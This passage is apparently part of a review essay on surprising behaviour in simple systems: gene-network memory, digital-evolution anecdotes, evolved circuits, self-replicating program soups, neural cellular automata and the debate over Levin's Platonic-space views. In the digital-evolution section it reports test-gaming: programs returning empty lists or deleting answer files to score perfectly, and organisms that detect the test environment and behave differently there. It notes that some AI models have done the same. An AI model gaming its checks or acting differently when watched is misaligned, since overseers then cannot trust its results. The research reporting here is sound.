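Recent work has only partly moved from models to cells. Sevlever and colleagues applied their method to mouse embryonic stem cells that had received temporary signals to specialise, but a lasting change after one signal is simpler than an association between two signals. *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models*, a 2025 preprint, deals with models. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory test of any associative memory that the surveys predicted.

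Such a test seems feasible. Researchers could choose a well-understood network in which the models predict an association. They would then find one drug that acts on the food node and another that acts on the bell node. Some cells would receive both drugs together, and others would receive them hours apart. Later, all the cells would receive only the bell drug. A response in the first group alone would be strong evidence of association, especially if the models had correctly predicted how long it would last.

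### Whether this is only switching between states

A signal moves these networks from one stable state to another, which a sceptic might say isn't learning. Biologists would agree that the signal does this. *Improvement of the memory function of a mutual repression network* defines memory in cellular circuits as a switch to another steady state that continues after the signal has gone.

Biswas and colleagues reply that a system has memory if past experience changes its later behaviour in a specific way, whatever the system consists of. They accept that even an electrical latch has memory by this definition. The sceptic's argument would also rule out memory in the brain. As Sorek and colleagues note, scientists generally believe that the brain's associative memory depends on nerve-cell connections that have several stable states, so switching between states may be how memory works.

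That reply is convincing about memory, but a dog can do much more than a latch. Whatever people call the latch's behaviour, further tests can show where a particular network falls between the two.

One set of tests concerns which stimuli a network can learn about. Sorek and colleagues describe animal conditioning as both specific and general. It is specific because a trained animal responds to the bell and not to everything, and general because many other stimuli could have been used instead of the bell. A latch with one input for the bell is specific but not general. Fernando and colleagues suggest connecting the input to a molecule that many outside signals can trigger. The cell could then learn about any of those signals, but a cell trained on one would respond to all the others too.

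Sorek and colleagues get around this with a larger model, in which each stimulus activates its own combination of receptors and each receptor has its own switch. One switch can then help to store several associations. They calculate that the number of associations a cell can hold grows with the square root of the number of switches, so a cell with 100 times as many switches could hold ten times as many associations. For a population of cells that don't interact, it grows in proportion to the number of switches, because random fluctuations lead different cells to store different parts of their experience.

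Experimenters could also test this model for generalisation. To test an animal, they train it with one tone and then play others. Animals usually respond less the more a tone differs from the original. In the model, two similar stimuli would activate many of the same receptors, so training with one should partly carry over to the other. The two-rule latch can't show this kind of generalisation because the bell is either present or absent.

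Another useful test is extinction, in which a trained dog gradually stops salivating if the bell keeps ringing without food. The latch would keep responding forever, since neither of its rules turns memory off. Sorek and colleagues' smaller model does lose its association, but in the opposite case, when food comes without the bell.

Fernando and colleagues write that their circuit shows extinction, but according to their equations, each trial with the bell alone should strengthen the memory as long as the bell still triggers the response protein. This is because the circuit makes more of the bell's weight protein when the bell signal and the response protein are present together. The memory fades only if the bell signal is absent for long enough.

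A designer could easily add extinction to the latch, with a rule that turns memory off when the bell rings without food. The latch would then return to its state before training, so it would need just as much training to learn the association again. An animal usually relearns faster than it learned the first time. If a gene network also relearned faster, its response to the bell could not depend on a single switch, because something else in the network must have kept a trace of the original training.

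## Reported surprises from evolved and self-organising programs

The surveys of gene networks counted failures as well as successes. Many of the best-known surprising programs, however, come from single experiments that researchers retell because something odd happened. These reports can show that a behaviour is possible, and often how it came about, but they seldom include how many similar experiments went as planned.

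### How researchers collected the stories

Many of the stories come from digital evolution, in which a computer breeds designs roughly as a farmer breeds animals. The computer starts with a population of designs, often random, and scores each with a fitness function, a formula for what the researcher wants. It makes more copies of the high-scoring designs, with random changes, and repeats the cycle. Some experiments have no fitness function, and self-copying programs compete for memory and computing time.

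Researchers mostly shared these stories by word of mouth until Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected some of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. Contributors of the chosen anecdotes became co-authors, so most of the accounts are first-hand. The team counts a result as surprising if it differs significantly from what the experimenter expected. Such behaviour is unpredicted in the sense used earlier, though the evidence is usually the experimenter's own recollection.

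### Loopholes in tests and simulators

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code. Its fitness function counts the tests that a changed program passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

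In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files. The scoring code gave full marks when there was nothing to compare, so that program and the rest of its population got perfect scores. These programs passed the tests without doing the job, as some AI models have done since.

A flaw in a simulator can have the same effect. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that calculated movement in short time steps. To save computing, it used longer steps for robots made of fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with so few cells, and therefore such long steps, that their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator checked for a collision. The simulator then corrected this by pushing the robots upwards, and they used the energy from these pushes to vibrate across the floor.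 The team fixed the problem by raising the robots' minimum size, increasing the damping on contact with the ground and changing how the simulator chose its time steps.

Charles Ofria's case shows how evolution can defeat a test without any intent to cheat. He was studying how self-copying programs cope with harmful mutations, and wanted to stop them from getting faster at copying themselves. His system measured each new mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied faster than their parents. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose anyway.

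Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Because the test removed only programs that copied themselves quickly during it, some had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs and then copy quickly in the main environment. He changed the inputs to match the main environment, but copying rates still rose. Programs could speed themselves up by performing certain tasks, and some now performed those tasks at random. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally stopped the increase by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

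Other surprises involved no error. One team used evolution to find the fastest way for a simulated six-legged robot to walk, given how often each foot touched the ground. The search covered every combination and found a way to walk even when no foot ever touched the ground, which the team had assumed was impossible. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

Lehman and colleagues introduce the stories by noting that nobody can predict what many programs will do without running them. Few of the stories depend on a claim that strong. Someone who had read the soft-robot simulator's code and thought about very small bodies could have foreseen the vibration, though Lehman and colleagues reasonably warn that a result looks more obvious once it has been explained.

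### A circuit with parts missing from its diagram

The code contained everything needed to explain what happened in the soft-robot case. That wasn't true of a circuit that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex presented at a 1996 conference. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he evolved it directly on a chip instead of in a simulator.

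The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic components, or cells, whose functions and connections software can change. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to output one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. A clock would have made this easy, but Thompson provided no clock or other timing component. Each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, while the waves repeated only every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds. Many people thought the task was impossible.

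He began with 50 random configurations. The computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it five bursts of each tone and scored it by the difference in average output voltage between the tones. Testing one configuration took about five seconds, and the whole experiment of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The last visible errors disappeared around generation 4,100.

Thompson then looked for the parts that mattered. Only about half of the cells and wires had a connected path to the output. He also held cells at constant values to see which ones he could disable without harming performance. The working circuit used just 32 cells, but some cells with no path to the output also mattered, and disabling one of them badly damaged performance. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

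A logic diagram shows each cell as a device that is either on or off. The real cells were groups of transistors with continuously varying voltages, and evolution selected configurations for what the transistors did, whether or not it fitted the diagram. Someone could have worked out every logical consequence of all 1,800 bits and still failed to predict the circuit's behaviour. More careful reasoning from the known parts was enough for Fung's sorting program, but the list of parts for Thompson's circuit was itself incomplete, and only measurements of the chip could reveal what was missing.

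Later measurements showed that the circuit's output depended on how long each pulse of the input wave lasted, and that the output settled within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. Yet the researchers could detect no activity in the circuit during the pulse. They worked out how most of the circuit turned a small initial difference into a steady output, and found that the unconnected cells lay along paths where signal delays were critical. But they could not find what recorded the length of the pulse. One guess was that an electric charge slowly built up or leaked away somewhere on the chip. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour.

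Thompson reports that the circuit worked perfectly across the 10°C range it had experienced during evolution. Lehman and colleagues, writing without Thompson as a co-author, slightly overstate its sensitivity when they say it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

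### Random programs that began to copy themselves

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with no fitness function. The experiment tested whether self-copying programs would appear if nobody wrote one or rewarded copying.

The researchers filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. These could move two heads along the program, add one to a byte or subtract one from it, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, or repeat a loop. In each round, or epoch, the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result for a limited time and split it back into two. Instructions and data shared the same bytes, so a program could overwrite itself or its partner.

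One self-replicator that appeared consists of a loop that copies a byte, moves the reading head right and moves the writing head left. This writes the program backwards into its partner, but the program is a palindrome, so the copy is identical to the original.

The team detected takeovers with a measure based on how compressible the soup was, since a soup full of copies is very repetitive. They ran each of four versions 1,000 times.

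| Starting soup | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with mutations | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random, with mutations | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one handwritten replicator | 128 | 22% |
| Random, with no mutations and a fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |

The short runs tested whether replicators were present at the start. A single replicator took over about a fifth of the time, so the three takeovers in these runs suggest that about 14 of the 1,000 soups began with one. That is far too few to explain the 400 takeovers in the long runs. The last row shows that mutations weren't necessary either. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

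Some of the same researchers have since qualified that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested for replicators directly by running a program next to random bytes and checking whether its copies still worked after several generations. This let them measure when the first replicator appeared, even if it never took over. They used a slightly different version of the language, in which the program's bytes also set where the heads start.

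| Search method | Average number of programs tested before finding a replicator |
|---|---|
| Interacting programs in a soup | 5,000,000 |
| New random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| New random programs, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can place the two heads exactly one program length apart. Knierim and colleagues describe the last method as about 25 times more efficient than the soup, but their counts of programs give a factor of 53. They may have counted the soup's interactions instead of its programs, and each interaction tests two programs.

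The fastest methods relied on people's knowledge of which bytes were instructions and where the heads should start. The soup had no such help and still beat uniform random sampling by a factor of six. But the help needed was slight, and Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction is not an unusually powerful way to search for replicators. Together the two papers show that interaction is enough to produce a replicator, though replicators can also be found without it. A replicator does need interaction to spread, because a program that never interacts with another has nowhere to put its copies.

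Whether replicators appear also depends on the language. In a version of Forth, a real programming language, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over nearly every soup within 1,000 epochs. Replicators also appeared among programs for an emulated Z80, a real microprocessor. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, none appeared after billions of executions, though handwritten ones often took over when the team added them. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the team could write was 60 bytes long. The team suspects that this length partly explains why none appeared, but has no general theory of which languages produce replicators.

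The soup's language already had an instruction for copying a byte, so copying did not have to arise from nothing. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts this area of research with John von Neumann's cellular automata, in which the basic rule is more general and the replicating pattern has to contain its own construction machinery. It also notes that John Koza had already found self-replicating programs in Lisp by random search.

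### Patterns that regrew after damage

Training can also give a system abilities that its makers didn't aim for. In 2020 Alexander Mordvintsev, a Google researcher, and colleagues including Levin published *Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis*, which introduced neural cellular automata. These run on a grid, like the Game of Life, but use a small neural network instead of a handwritten rule.

Each cell holds 16 numbers. Three give its colour, one shows whether it is alive, and the other twelve have no fixed meaning. Every cell uses the same network, with about 8,000 weights, to update its numbers from its own state and its neighbours'. The team trained the network to grow a picture, such as a lizard, from one cell.

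At first they scored the picture only after a limited number of steps. When they let the trained automata run for longer, some patterns died out and others grew without stopping. So they began reusing the final states of earlier training runs as starting points, which meant the network also had to maintain a finished pattern.

They then let three models trained this way grow for 100 steps and damaged the patterns by removing half or cutting a square from the centre. The lizard regrew well, although nobody had trained it on deliberate damage. Quanta Magazine (2025) likewise reports that Mordvintsev had not deliberately bred his virtual butterflies to regrow lost parts.

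The training partly explains this regrowth. Early in training, the reused states included many incomplete and incorrect patterns, so the network was trained to complete pictures that were partly wrong. But this didn't guarantee regrowth. The three models had the same training settings and responded differently to damage. The team warns that such a model could also fail to respond to damage, grow uncontrollably or destroy itself. When they erased circular areas of the patterns during training, regrowth became much more reliable, even after rectangular cuts, which the training had not included.

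Later work found similar limits. *Multi-Texture Synthesis through Signal Responsive Neural Cellular Automata* (2024) reports that automata trained on one texture could repair it without being trained to. An automaton trained on several textures filled the damaged area with patches of the wrong textures until the researchers added damage to its training. *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) also adapted the training, but repair became less reliable as the damaged area grew. *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (2025) reports better results. Researchers trained a model only to tell in which direction a shape was damaged, then used its predictions to restore almost all the shapes they tried.

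### Which surprises people have explained

Investigation explained most of the surprises in Lehman and colleagues' collection. Babak Hodjat's system, for example, produced signal-routing solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work. His team tested them on every possible case, expecting to find a mistake, but every answer was correct. When the team examined the code, they found that part of the solutions' logic lay in the order in which the system evaluated the rules.

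A few cases remained unexplained. An evolved player of the Atari game *Q\*bert* found a way to finish the first level without advancing to the next. The platforms blinked and the score kept rising, reaching nearly a million. The previous record was about 24,000. Lehman and colleagues give no cause for this bug. Evolved hardware can be even harder to explain. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) quotes two researchers, Bird and Layzell, who struggled to understand how their evolved oscillator circuits worked.

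A surprise that nobody has explained may still be explainable. *Q\*bert* is a fixed program, so an engineer could trace its steps to find out why the level doesn't end. Thompson's circuit is harder to explain because connecting a probe sometimes changed or destroyed the behaviour under study.

### Why nobody knows how common surprises are

Scientific papers probably understate how often these surprises occur. Lehman and colleagues suggest that researchers leave them out because surprise is subjective, because the odd result often interfered with the question they were studying, and because journals expect an account of the final, successful experiment. A researcher who fixes a loophole and reruns the experiment may never mention the first attempt.

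Lehman and colleagues' own collection has the opposite bias, because they asked only for surprising stories and then chose the best. The 32 stories are good evidence that careful researchers can overlook a loophole. But they could have come from a hundred experiments or a hundred thousand, so they can't support the suggestion that surprise may be "a universal property of all complex evolving systems". Lehman and colleagues recognise that they haven't measured how common surprises are, and propose surveying researchers. It would be more reliable for researchers to write down what they expect before each experiment and report every result.

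The soup experiments come closer to this, because the 40% figure counts all 1,000 runs, including the roughly 600 in which nothing took over. But that rate is for one language and one run length, and the Forth and SUBLEQ results show how much it can change with the language.

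## Whether unplanned behaviour counts as problem-solving

People can agree that replicators took over in 40% of the soups and still disagree about whether the soups solved a problem. They argue more about sorting cells and gene networks, because Levin describes these in words that most biologists reserve for animals. In *Mark Solms and Michael Levin Discuss Explicit and Implicit Behavioral Drives*, a recorded conversation with a neuropsychologist, he says that a cell holding the number 4 wants a 5 on its right and a 3 on its left. A sceptic would reply that the cell only compares numbers.

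### Levin's scale of agency

In his 2022 framework, the Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere, Levin doesn't draw a sharp line between things that have minds and things that don't. *Technological approach to mind everywhere, after Levin (2022)*, a reader's summary, describes the framework's basic unit as a "Self", a system that can spend energy to reach particular states despite obstacles. Researchers have to determine by experiment how much agency such a system has.

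These experiments are meant to find the easiest way to change what the system does. You can change a mechanical clock only by altering its parts, but you can give a thermostat a new target temperature and it will adjust the heating itself. You can also change a dog's behaviour with rewards, or a person's with reasons. Levin puts these systems on one scale and thinks we should try the different methods on an unfamiliar system before deciding where it belongs.

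He holds that underestimating a system can be harmful, as overestimating it can. Someone who tries to train a clock wastes time, while someone who treats a dog as a clock has to control every muscle when they could have trained it with a biscuit. If a drug stops working because a gene network has habituated to it, a doctor who thinks only about the network's wiring may try to edit genes when a second stimulus would restore the response. Both errors can also cause moral harm, since people may mistreat a being that can suffer or make sacrifices for a machine that can't.

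Levin's flatworm experiments are a good reason to try more than one method. *Does a Worm Have Thoughts?*, McCormick's profile for LIFE magazine, describes how researchers briefly disrupted the electrical signals among a worm's cells without touching its genes. The cells then grew a second head where the tail should have been. When the researchers cut off both heads and put the worm in plain water, it grew two heads again. This resembles resetting a thermostat, because the researchers changed the target and the cells did the building.

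In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* (2026), Levin writes that an orthopaedic surgeon should see a patient's body as a machine, while a psychoanalyst should see the patient as an agent looking for meaning. So when he says a system has goals, he is partly recommending a way to work with it. He and David Resnik have argued in the journal *Biological Theory* that biologists need concepts such as intelligence and intentionality to guide their experiments. *The Levin Teleology Revolution Is Here* (2026), an article on the intelligent-design website Science and Culture, welcomes this as a return to purpose in biology, while acknowledging that Levin keeps his ideas separate from intelligent design.

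None of this requires anything outside physics, as Levin himself says in a recorded conversation with Resnik. Tissue that reduces its distance from a target state as it grows is compatible with a traditional view of biology, and Levin has other reasons for going beyond that view.

### The argument of *Ingressing Minds*

Levin (2026) proposes in *Ingressing Minds*, a paper in the journal *Philosophies*, that a structured space of non-physical patterns shapes physical things, and that some of these patterns are minds. He thinks the patterns enter the world, or "ingress", through bodies and machines. He calls the space Platonic after Plato, who held that abstract forms exist apart from the physical world. He described his thoughts as speculative and "very much in flux" when he introduced a preprint of the paper in *Platonic space* (2025).

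He has since set out the argument step by step in *A short argument on Platonic Space* (2026), where he invites readers to decide which step they reject. In a talk on the same argument, he says how firmly he holds each part.

| Step | Levin's confidence | What the sorting and gene-network results add |
|---|---|---|
| Some facts, such as the value of *e*, are not physical, and we discover them | Hard to argue with | Nothing |
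| These facts shape the physical world, which can't change them, so physicalism is false | Hard to argue with, though people may dislike the conclusion | Further examples of mathematics at work |
| The facts form an ordered space that we can explore | An optional assumption | Nothing so far |
| The space also contains patterns with agency, including minds | A possibility to test | Conditioning, if a network's ability to learn is such a pattern |
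| Machines and algorithms can be interfaces for these patterns | He says experiments have shown it | His main evidence from simple programs |
| We are the patterns, and our bodies are their interfaces | A speculation | Nothing |

Physicalism is the view that everything is physical. Levin's case against it starts with numbers such as *e*, the base of natural logarithms, which is about 2.718. Once mathematicians have chosen some basic assumptions, they cannot choose its value. His biological example is the cicadas that come out every 13 or 17 years. He argues that a full explanation of these cycles has to involve prime numbers, because prime cycles help the insects avoid predators. Thirteen would still be prime even if the physical constants had been different at the Big Bang.

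Showing that prime numbers cause anything is harder. In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, Levin adopts the computer scientist Judea Pearl's idea that A causes B if changing A would have made B different. But by his own account nobody can change a mathematical fact, so no experiment could test whether the cicadas would behave differently if 13 were not prime. A physicalist can accept that arithmetic helps to explain cicadas without accepting that it acts on them. Levin also judges causes by how much they help us to understand, and calls the resulting dependence on an observer "a feature, not a bug". This standard makes it easier to call mathematics a cause but weakens the claim.

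Levin's claim about machines depends much more on the sorting study. In a passage from the paper quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 474*, Levin writes that machines do things "allowed by the algorithm but not directly prescribed by it", and that these include intelligence. He links them to a freedom that physics does not determine.

This conflates two claims. If he means that the behaviour isn't written in the code, he is right, but nearly every program has some behaviour like that. If he means that the behaviour doesn't follow from the program, the sorting study gives no evidence for it. The rules, the starting row and the order in which the cells take turns determine the whole run, and whatever sets that order in a computer is an ordinary physical cause.

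Levin could answer that the extra ingredient is mathematics itself. In bubble sort, swapping two out-of-order neighbours reduces the number of out-of-order pairs by exactly one, though no line of the code states this and no programmer decided it. He would count this as something the program gets beyond what its programmer supplied. That is a reasonable way to talk about theorems, but every working program benefits from some theorem, and this doesn't make the theorem a mind.

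*Ingressing Minds* makes a more specific argument in the abstract of its 2025 preprint: "surprising competencies" suggest an additional input when they appear in systems with no history of selection for them, though complexity and unpredictability alone are not enough. This inference holds only if the competence is real and the rules don't adequately explain it. Bubble sort doesn't meet the first condition, because it can't move its numbers past an immovable cell. Selection sort can, but its rule explains how. The two-rule latch passes Pavlov's test, but its rules clearly explain why.

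Levin also says that his group is trying to measure how much computation a system gets for free. To show this convincingly, the group would have to name a task, count the steps that the rules require and show that the system finished in fewer. The clustering in mixed rows doesn't show this, because a mix of bubble and insertion cells still makes one swap for every inversion in the starting row.

### How people have replied

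Natalie Wolchover's column for Quanta Magazine, *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (2026), opens with Levin admitting that this view has drawn more pushback than any of his other unpopular positions. He added that time would show whether he was right and that he had committed to the view.

Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, is sympathetic to the paper and urges his readers to spend a few hours with it. But he finds no "home-run experiments" supporting it, only odd results that are consistent with its argument. One of these is the clustering of sorting cells, which he calls unexplained, though differences in how the cells move can account for it.

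Brian Miller objects from an intelligent design perspective. In *Burgess’s Ultimate Engineering Challenges Maverick Michael Levin* (2026), also on Science and Culture, he asks why a space of patterns should supply living things with only optimal designs and never defective ones. He concludes that a designer must have chosen them. Most biologists would reject his premise, since bodies have plenty of defects, and would credit natural selection for what works well. But even without a designer, Miller's objection raises a good question about what determines the patterns that a particular body or program receives. Levin accepts that he has to answer it. He wants to know, for instance, why his anthrobots, small swimming clusters of human cells, have four types of behaviour.

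The philosopher Matt Segall disagrees with Levin on friendlier terms. Levin suspects that the patterns are active and seem eager to come through. In *A Dialogue with Michael Levin*, Segall suggests that Alfred North Whitehead, the philosopher behind the word "ingression", would instead have treated the forms as pure possibilities, some of which actual events select and make definite.

Some biologists reject the approach much earlier in the argument. *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (Segall, 2024) reports that the systems biologist Johannes Jaeger attacked Levin's older framework in a caustic post titled "Why TAME is lame". Jaeger (2023) holds that algorithms are and will remain automated tools for computation. If he is right, no experiment on sorting programs could reveal a goal, however well the programs handled obstacles.

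### The deflationary view

Someone can doubt that sorting cells have goals without deciding what algorithms are in general. On the deflationary view, the rules produce a sequence of states, and an observer chooses something to measure and calls it a goal when it rises.

Brett Hall takes a similar view in *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3* (2026), the last episode of a three-part podcast series. Its subtitle includes "Bait and Switch" and "Surprising?". "Bait and Switch" presumably refers to the objection, which vladiim credits to Hall, that Levin redesigned the algorithms before reporting that their behaviour was surprising.

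People easily attribute goals to things they see moving. Eurasia Review's *Could An Equation Feel Anything?* recounts a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short animated film of two triangles and a disk moving around near a box with a door. Asked to describe what happened, 33 students in one group of 34 described the actions of living beings. The shapes had no motives, but their movements looked like chasing and hiding.

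Measures can mislead in the same way. For any program that stops, an observer can count the remaining steps. This count falls by one at every step, so by this measure the program makes perfect progress towards wherever it ends up. If the last swap fails, Fung's program ends with 1, 3, 2, and the count still falls steadily to zero. Nobody would say that the program wanted to put 3 before 2. Bubble sort also seems to backtrack if we measure sortedness, but not if we count inversions.

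The deflationary view is weaker when its only argument is that the behaviour follows from rules. A person's behaviour may also follow from the laws of physics, and few people would conclude that nobody has goals. Levin emphasises this point and says that machines and living things lie on the same spectrum. A sceptic therefore has to say what a person does that a sorting cell doesn't. One possible answer is that a person who wants something will keep finding ways to get it when conditions change, which an observer can test without settling the metaphysical question.

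### Whether a rock can run a program

Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object carries out every finite automaton, a simple abstract machine with a limited number of states. His argument lets an observer choose how to label the object's states after the event.

A rock's atoms never return to exactly the same arrangement, so at four successive moments the rock is in four different physical states. Fung's program takes the row 2, 3, 1 through 3, 2, 1 and back to 2, 3, 1 before finishing at 1, 2, 3. An observer can label the rock's first and third states "2, 3, 1", its second "3, 2, 1" and its fourth "1, 2, 3". With these labels, the rock has sorted three numbers.

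John Searle made a similar claim in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He wrote that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in the wall matched the program's structure. He concluded that computation exists only relative to someone who treats an object's states as symbols, so scientists cannot discover it in the object as a physical property.

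David Chalmers replied to Putnam in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), arguing that a system carries out a computation only if it would also have responded correctly to inputs it did not receive. Fung's program would also have sorted 3, 1, 2. The rock's labels cover only the four states that occurred, so they don't specify what the rock would have done with another row.

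Chalmers found that this condition wasn't quite enough, because an object with a dial and a reliable record of its inputs can still satisfy it too easily if the machine's whole state is a single label. He also required the state to have separate parts that affect one another as the parts of the computation do. A computer running cell-view sorting meets this requirement, since each number has its own place in memory and changing one number changes the later swaps.

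Searle accepted that a stricter definition might exclude the wall, but he thought symbols would still need an observer. On his view, the electrical states in the computer count as a 4 and a 5 only because people use them that way. Chalmers's conditions can show that the computer really sorts, in the sense that it would have sorted other rows too, but they don't show that it wants to sort.

Requiring predictions about untried cases is also useful when someone claims that a system has a goal. A rise in one run is like the rock's four labels, because an observer can describe any outcome as success. The claim becomes informative when it predicts what the system would do from another starting point or with something in its way.

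### Dennett's test of prediction

Daniel Dennett used prediction as a test for whether something has goals. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance is to apply the laws of physics, and the design stance is to assume that the thing will work as its designer intended. The intentional stance is to treat it as an agent and predict that it will do whatever makes sense given its beliefs and desires.

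The intentional stance is useful when it helps someone predict behaviour. A chess program's opponent can assume that it wants to win and predict, without reading its code, that it will take an undefended queen. Dennett uses a lectern as an example of where the stance is pointless. Someone could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but that doesn't help predict that it will stay still, which everyone already knew.

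Dennett doesn't think this makes goals mere fictions. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he used Conway's Game of Life, where an observer who follows gliders can predict the grid with far less computation than one who updates every cell. The prediction has a small risk of being wrong, because something may hit the glider. He counted such patterns as real because people who ignore them miss predictions they could have made.

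Bubble sort on a row with one immovable cell is a fair test of whether attributing goals to an algorithm helps predict its behaviour. An observer who treats the immovable cell as a wall can predict the average number of sorting errors almost exactly. Assuming that the algorithm wants a sorted row and will find a way round the obstacle gives a worse prediction, because the row would then end up fully sorted, which almost never happens.

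Assuming a goal works better for selection sort than for bubble sort. An observer who assumes that the other numbers will get into order around the frozen cell can correctly predict the average number of errors in a moment, whereas tracing the run would take hundreds of swaps. Following the rules gives the same answer, but nobody designed them for frozen cells, so the observer has predicted behaviour that nobody planned. On this evidence, Dennett could accept that selection sort has a very modest goal and deny that bubble sort has one.

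The obvious intentional description of the two-rule latch in gene networks is that it has come to expect food when the bell rings. This correctly predicts that the bell alone will produce a response after training. But it also wrongly predicts that the response will fade if the food never comes, because an animal that expects food gradually stops responding, while the latch responds forever. The description "the switch is on" is shorter and predicts both results correctly.

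The larger network models in Biswas and colleagues' survey are a less clear case. After training on one association and then another, every network had lost both, which an observer who thought of them as animals would not expect. But a new stimulus often revives an animal's response after habituation, which gives a biologist a reason to look for such a stimulus in a gene network. The team found one in most of the models that habituated. The equations produced every result, but comparing the models with animals was a good way to decide which experiments to run.

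The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* argues that whether an AI system really wants something affects what we should predict about it. It disputes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's claim that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary". If the essay is right, Dennett's test should eventually detect the difference. If two systems would behave identically in every situation, it is still possible that only one of them is conscious, but no behavioural test would show which.

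### What humility requires

For Levin, humility means giving even a four-line program or a handful of chemicals the tests that psychologists use on animals. A researcher who assumes that such things are too simple to learn will never find out whether they can. The survey of gene networks shows that this is good advice whether or not a Platonic space exists.

A deflationist wants people to be humble about their own interpretations by choosing the measure and writing down a prediction before the run, then comparing the result with a null model. Under Dennett's test, they should also stop talking about goals when a plainer description predicts the behaviour just as well. Levin has no reason to reject either requirement, since he says that claims about agency are empirical.

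They disagree about what surprise is evidence of. In *Space for a Post Critical Platonism*, Turkis discusses Levin's xenobots, clusters of frog skin cells that move around by themselves. The scientists did not know for sure what the cells would do, and Turkis thinks this calls for an additional explanation, which Levin's Platonic space is meant to provide. A deflationist would first look for the explanation in what the scientists didn't know about the cells. Fung's program astonished him until he had an algebraic proof, but the proof didn't change the program, so his astonishment was not evidence that the program had a mind.

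Levin can fairly reply that he relies on competence as well as surprise, and explaining a competence doesn't remove it. Selection sort gets round a frozen cell just as well once we know how it works. But that also means we can credit it with the ability without supposing that anything besides the rules, the starting row and the computer contributed.

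## Experiments on trained neural networks

Selection sort's rule takes a few lines to state, so anyone can check that it explains how the program gets around a frozen cell, which nobody can do with a network's billions of weights. One might argue that if ten lines of code can surprise the person who wrote them, developers should expect a network that large to surprise them too.

This is a sound reason for caution. Fung could read every line of his program and still expected it to jumble the row. If reading all of a four-line program isn't enough to predict what it does, reading is unlikely to be enough for a network with billions of parts that nobody wrote.

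The inference supports little beyond that. It doesn't show how often surprises occur, because people mostly report the small programs that surprised them. It also doesn't help a developer who accepts that a new model will probably do something unexpected decide whether to test for skill at breaking into computers or at composing music.

More parts don't always make a system harder to predict. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without following any of its molecules. Similarly, developers can often forecast a large network's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by fitting curves called scaling laws to the losses of much smaller networks. Forecasts of how well a model will do particular tasks are much less reliable, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026).

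Sorting programs also differ from neural networks in how well people understand their parts. A programmer who writes "swap if the left number is larger" knows what that rule does by itself, and the surprise comes from combining it with other rules. A training procedure may set a weight to 0.0317 because that reduced the network's errors, and at first nobody knows what the weight is for, if anything. Experiments on networks are therefore much better evidence about networks than an analogy with sorting.

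### An ability that ordinary prompts didn't reveal

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues trained small image generators on pictures of simple shapes. These were diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left. In the main experiment, each picture was 32 pixels square and showed a circle that was red or blue and large or small. Each prompt was a short list of numbers giving the circle's colour and size.

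The team trained the models on 2,048 pictures each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, but none of small blue circles. At many points in training, they prompted the models for small blue circles and used a separate network to classify the colour and size of the output.

The models learned a concept faster if it made a bigger difference to the picture. For example, they learned colour faster when the contrast between red and blue was stronger. When one concept was much easier than the other, the models at first produced something close to a picture from their training data. If size was easier, a request for a small blue circle gave something like a small red one. Later in training, the pictures shifted quite suddenly towards the right colour.

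Park and colleagues suspected that the models could already draw small blue circles at this turn, before ordinary prompts could get them to do it. They trained a model five times from different random starting weights and compared three ways of asking for the circles. In the table, a step is one adjustment of the weights.

| Method | What it changes | When it produced small blue circles |
|---|---|---|
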